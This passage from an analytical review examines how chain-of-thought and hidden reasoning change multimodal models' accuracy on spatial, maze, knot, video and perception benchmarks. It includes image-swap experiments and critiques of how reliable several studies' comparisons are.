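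Zhang made a cleaner comparison on the cue-factorial set by turning off DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's hidden reasoning for both the direct and CoT prompts. CoT raised the model's accuracy from 89.5% to 90.7%, correcting 64 wrong answers and making 45 right ones wrong. Molmo-7B-D had similar accuracy with direct answers (88.2%) but lost 13.1 points with CoT. At least one commercial model therefore avoids the drop even when it answers directly without hidden reasoning.

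The rationales suggest this is because these models, unlike open models on photographs, write relations about as accurately as they answer directly. On hard questions that the models got right directly, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon wrote a false relation less than 1% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 19.1%. Questions that the models got right only with a rationale roughly offset the resulting losses. In every model, as in the open ones, the answer almost always agreed with the written relation. For the models that reason before a direct answer, however, the similar accuracy may only mean that both answers come from written reasoning.

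On photographs, CoT also lowered accuracy for the open models but not, on average, for the six. It changed the six models' average accuracy by +0.8 points on BLINK's depth questions and 0.0 on its spatial relations questions, compared with −7.2 and −4.4 for the open models. These sets have only 124 and 143 questions, and the largest change for any of the six was about five questions.

In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti and colleagues found similarly small effects in the GPT models they tested. Averaged over the 13 spatial benchmarks, CoT changed scores by +0.5 points for GPT-4o, +0.4 for GPT-4.1-mini, +0.1 for GPT-5-mini, −0.7 for GPT-5 and −1.2 for GPT-5-nano. The seven ordinary open models they tested lost 2.5 points on average with CoT.

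GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini are more informative because neither reasons in hidden tokens, though the base prompt left them free to explain their answers. The GPT-5 models normally reason in hidden tokens, so the comparison for them may again be between two kinds of reasoning.

Kancheti and colleagues suggest that the GPT models avoid the loss because they write less. GPT-5-mini's visible rationales averaged about 350 characters, compared with 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and contained none of the "wait" and "let me reconsider" passages common in open reasoning models. But the visible text may only summarize longer hidden reasoning. Short rationales also don't prevent the loss in open models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rationales averaged 75 tokens in Zhang's main test, roughly the length of GPT-5-mini's, and it still lost 3.9 points.

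### Swapping the image under a commercial model's rationale

Zhang repeated the test that swaps the image but keeps the rationale fixed, because an unchanged score doesn't show whether a model still uses the image after writing a rationale. Each model received its own earlier rationale, with the conclusion removed, as if it had just written it. A new message then showed either the original drawing or its opposite and asked for only the option letter, at the lowest reasoning setting. The table gives the image effect in points, where 100 means the answer always follows the image.

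| Model | Hard set, direct | Hard set, rationale fixed | Cue-factorial set, direct | Cue-factorial set, rationale fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.3 | 92.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.0 | 1.3 | 99.3 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14.0 | 2.7 | 76.0 | 12.8 |
| HY4 | 18.0 | 4.1 | 76.7 | 10.7 |

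Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new image as closely as they did without writing a rationale. Claude pointed out the mismatch in 8% of its replies to swapped images on the hard set and 33% on the cue-factorial set. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 followed their written rationales instead, like the open models. Also removing mid-sentence conclusions raised their image effects on the cue-factorial set to 21–25 points, still far below their direct scores.

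The three models that kept to their text are the same three that Zhang queried with reasoning off. Claude wrote hidden reasoning every time it saw a swapped image, GPT-6 Astra did so on 145 of 150 hard questions, and Gemini 4 Argon doesn't report its use of hidden reasoning. The groups could differ because of the chance to reason after seeing the new image, which would let a model compare the image with its earlier text, rather than because some companies have solved the problem.

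GPT-6 Astra's results are mixed. On the five hard pairs that it answered without hidden reasoning, it gave the same answer to both images. On the cue-factorial set, it followed the image perfectly on 59 pairs without hidden reasoning. GPT-6 Astra determined when to reason, so these groups may differ in difficulty. Running Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning turned on for the final answer would show whether reasoning alone makes a model look at the image again.

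Claude's ability to check the image protects it from text that contradicts what it sees, but not from its own misreadings. In the 17 hard questions where Claude had written a false relation about the original drawing, its image effect was −52.9 points, compared with +90.2 for the 133 where the relation was true. A negative effect means that the answers changed when the image was swapped, but in the wrong direction. Claude evidently looked at the drawings again and misread many of them again.

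A related test suggests that most of these models also detect when an image contains no shapes. Given a plain grey image, five of the six replied that the shapes were absent at least 99.3% of the time. The sixth, Gemini 4 Argon, described faint shapes and a depth order in 9.3% of its replies on the hard set and 17.3% on the cue-factorial set.

### Puzzles, mazes and knots

A rationale can add little on spatial questions with two options, but the gains from reasoning are much larger on puzzles. In *Game2Real-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 1,000 computer-generated game questions and 400 questions about real photographs, videos and maps. The games include Battleship, Mancala, a sliding-vehicle puzzle, and mazes with keys and locked doors. A typical task is to give the shortest route through a maze, which can take 46 moves. A game answer earns credit only if all of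 it is right.

The researchers ran four of the models with thinking turned off and compared the results with their main results. Both runs used the prompt "Answer directly. Do not explain your reasoning.", so the comparison tests the models' built-in reasoning, not CoT prompting.

| Model | Thinking off (%) | Main settings (%) | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13.1 | 19.3 | +6.2 |
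| Step3-VL-10B | 18.3 | 24.2 | +6.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.4 | 38.5 | +11.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 28.3 | 69.8 | +41.5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol's result is the most trustworthy. OpenAI's API lets users set its reasoning to "none", and the usage records show that the model wrote no reasoning tokens with this setting. It also had the larger output limit in that condition, so a lack of space can't explain the low score.

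The Gemma row is doubtful because the software recorded thinking as off by default in the main run too, so the gain would have come from other settings. Step3-VL-10B ran with different output limits and sampling settings in the two conditions.

Liu, Feng and colleagues conclude that larger models make better use of reasoning, but at most two rows of results are reliable, and they come from very different models, so they give little support for a trend. The benchmark also leans towards tasks that need many written steps. Constraint puzzles and sequential planning make up 800 of the 1,400 questions, and only 278 test fine-grained perception.

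The researchers don't report the effect of thinking by type of task, so the overall gain could include no gain on perception. If thinking had left GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the 278 perception questions unchanged, an average gain of 52 points on the other 1,122 would produce the same overall gain. Even with thinking on, the model's lowest score among the game tasks was 53.9%, on fine-grained perception, compared with more than 81% on constraint puzzles and planning.

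On mazes, GPT models show the same large gain from reasoning, but not every company's models do. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) counted how many mazes each model solved from a picture at different reasoning settings. GPT-5.4 solved 12 without reasoning, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium, while GPT-5.5 solved 15, 92 and 96. Breadth-first search, the BFS in the title, is a standard way of exploring a maze one step at a time, and a model can carry it out in text once it has read the walls.

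Every Claude model solved between 2 and 6 mazes at every setting, and low effort cut Claude Sonnet's count from 6 to 2. Gemini models, whose reasoning users couldn't control, did about as well as GPT-5.4 at low or medium effort. Misreading the walls could explain the Claude results, since searching a wrong map longer doesn't help, but so could other weaknesses.

Knots allow a more direct check of whether the image is the obstacle, because the same question can come as a picture or as text. Liu and Liu (2026), in *The Gordian Knot for VLMs*, used drawings of knotted loops, along with a code that lists every crossing in a drawing. The 2,000 questions include whether two drawings show the same knot and which single move turns one drawing into another. Thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy from 43.0% to 52.3% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 51.7% to 54.6%. (The paper's abstract gives a smaller gain for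 Claude, 1.65 points.)

Much of this gain came from questions that gave the knots as codes. With thinking, both companies' models went from near chance to between 80% and 90% accuracy at judging from the codes whether two versions of a knot were mirror images. This 100-question task accounts for at least half of Claude's 59 additional correct answers. GPT-5 with thinking also identified the connecting move 88% of the time from codes, but failed at the same task from pictures.

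No model could write the correct code for a drawing, and even under lenient scoring, the best result was 4 knots out of 100. Claude and GPT-5 could therefore reason much better about a knot given to them as text than about one they had to read from a drawing. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 had the same limitation on the Rush Hour puzzles.

### Video and questions that mostly test seeing

Results on moving scenes are more mixed. In *ViSTR-Bench* (2026), which covers motion, spatial relations and predicting what will happen next, thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 56.1% to 62.0% and Seed-2.0-Pro's from 56.8% to 60.1%. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 55.4% to 54.7%, a drop small enough to be chance.

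*PerceptionComp* (2026) tests models on video questions that require several observations in sequence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose consistently as its reasoning budget grew from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Visual forgetting should eventually lower accuracy as reasoning gets longer. The type of question may explain why that didn't happen here, since written notes on who appeared and when are useful in a long video.

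The evidence is less encouraging for single-image tasks that mainly test perception. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) found that CoT raised GPT-4o's score by an average of 1.1 points. The gains came on inductive and deductive puzzles, while CoT helped little or hurt on spotting differences between pictures, 3D spatial reasoning and counting patterns. GPT-5-mini improved as its reasoning budget rose from low to moderate, and then improved more slowly.

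Stronger models may benefit more partly because they read images more accurately while they reason. For *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), BedBench's developers labelled a set of rationales by hand. Of the 21 that ended in a right answer, 16 contained a passage of good perception, compared with 3 of the 44 that ended in a wrong one. Two Gemini models wrote 30 of the 43 such passages. In terms of the earlier formula, the Gemini models have a higher $r$, the chance of putting the facts into text correctly.

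None of these tests of 2026 models covers faces, bird species or aircraft variants, where models from 2024 lost up to 14 points when they reasoned in words before answering. The "fine-grained perception" questions in Game2Real-Bench are about matching contours, finding hidden objects and completing pictures. The closest recent evidence is the medical comparison, in which Gemini 3 Flash lost accuracy with CoT.

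Liu, Geng and colleagues' 2024 face-matching test would be easy to repeat on GPT-5.6-Sol, with reasoning set to "none" and then at its default. If the repeat included the version in which all the faces share one description, it would show whether reasoning still hurts face matching in a model that gains 41.5 points from reasoning elsewhere.
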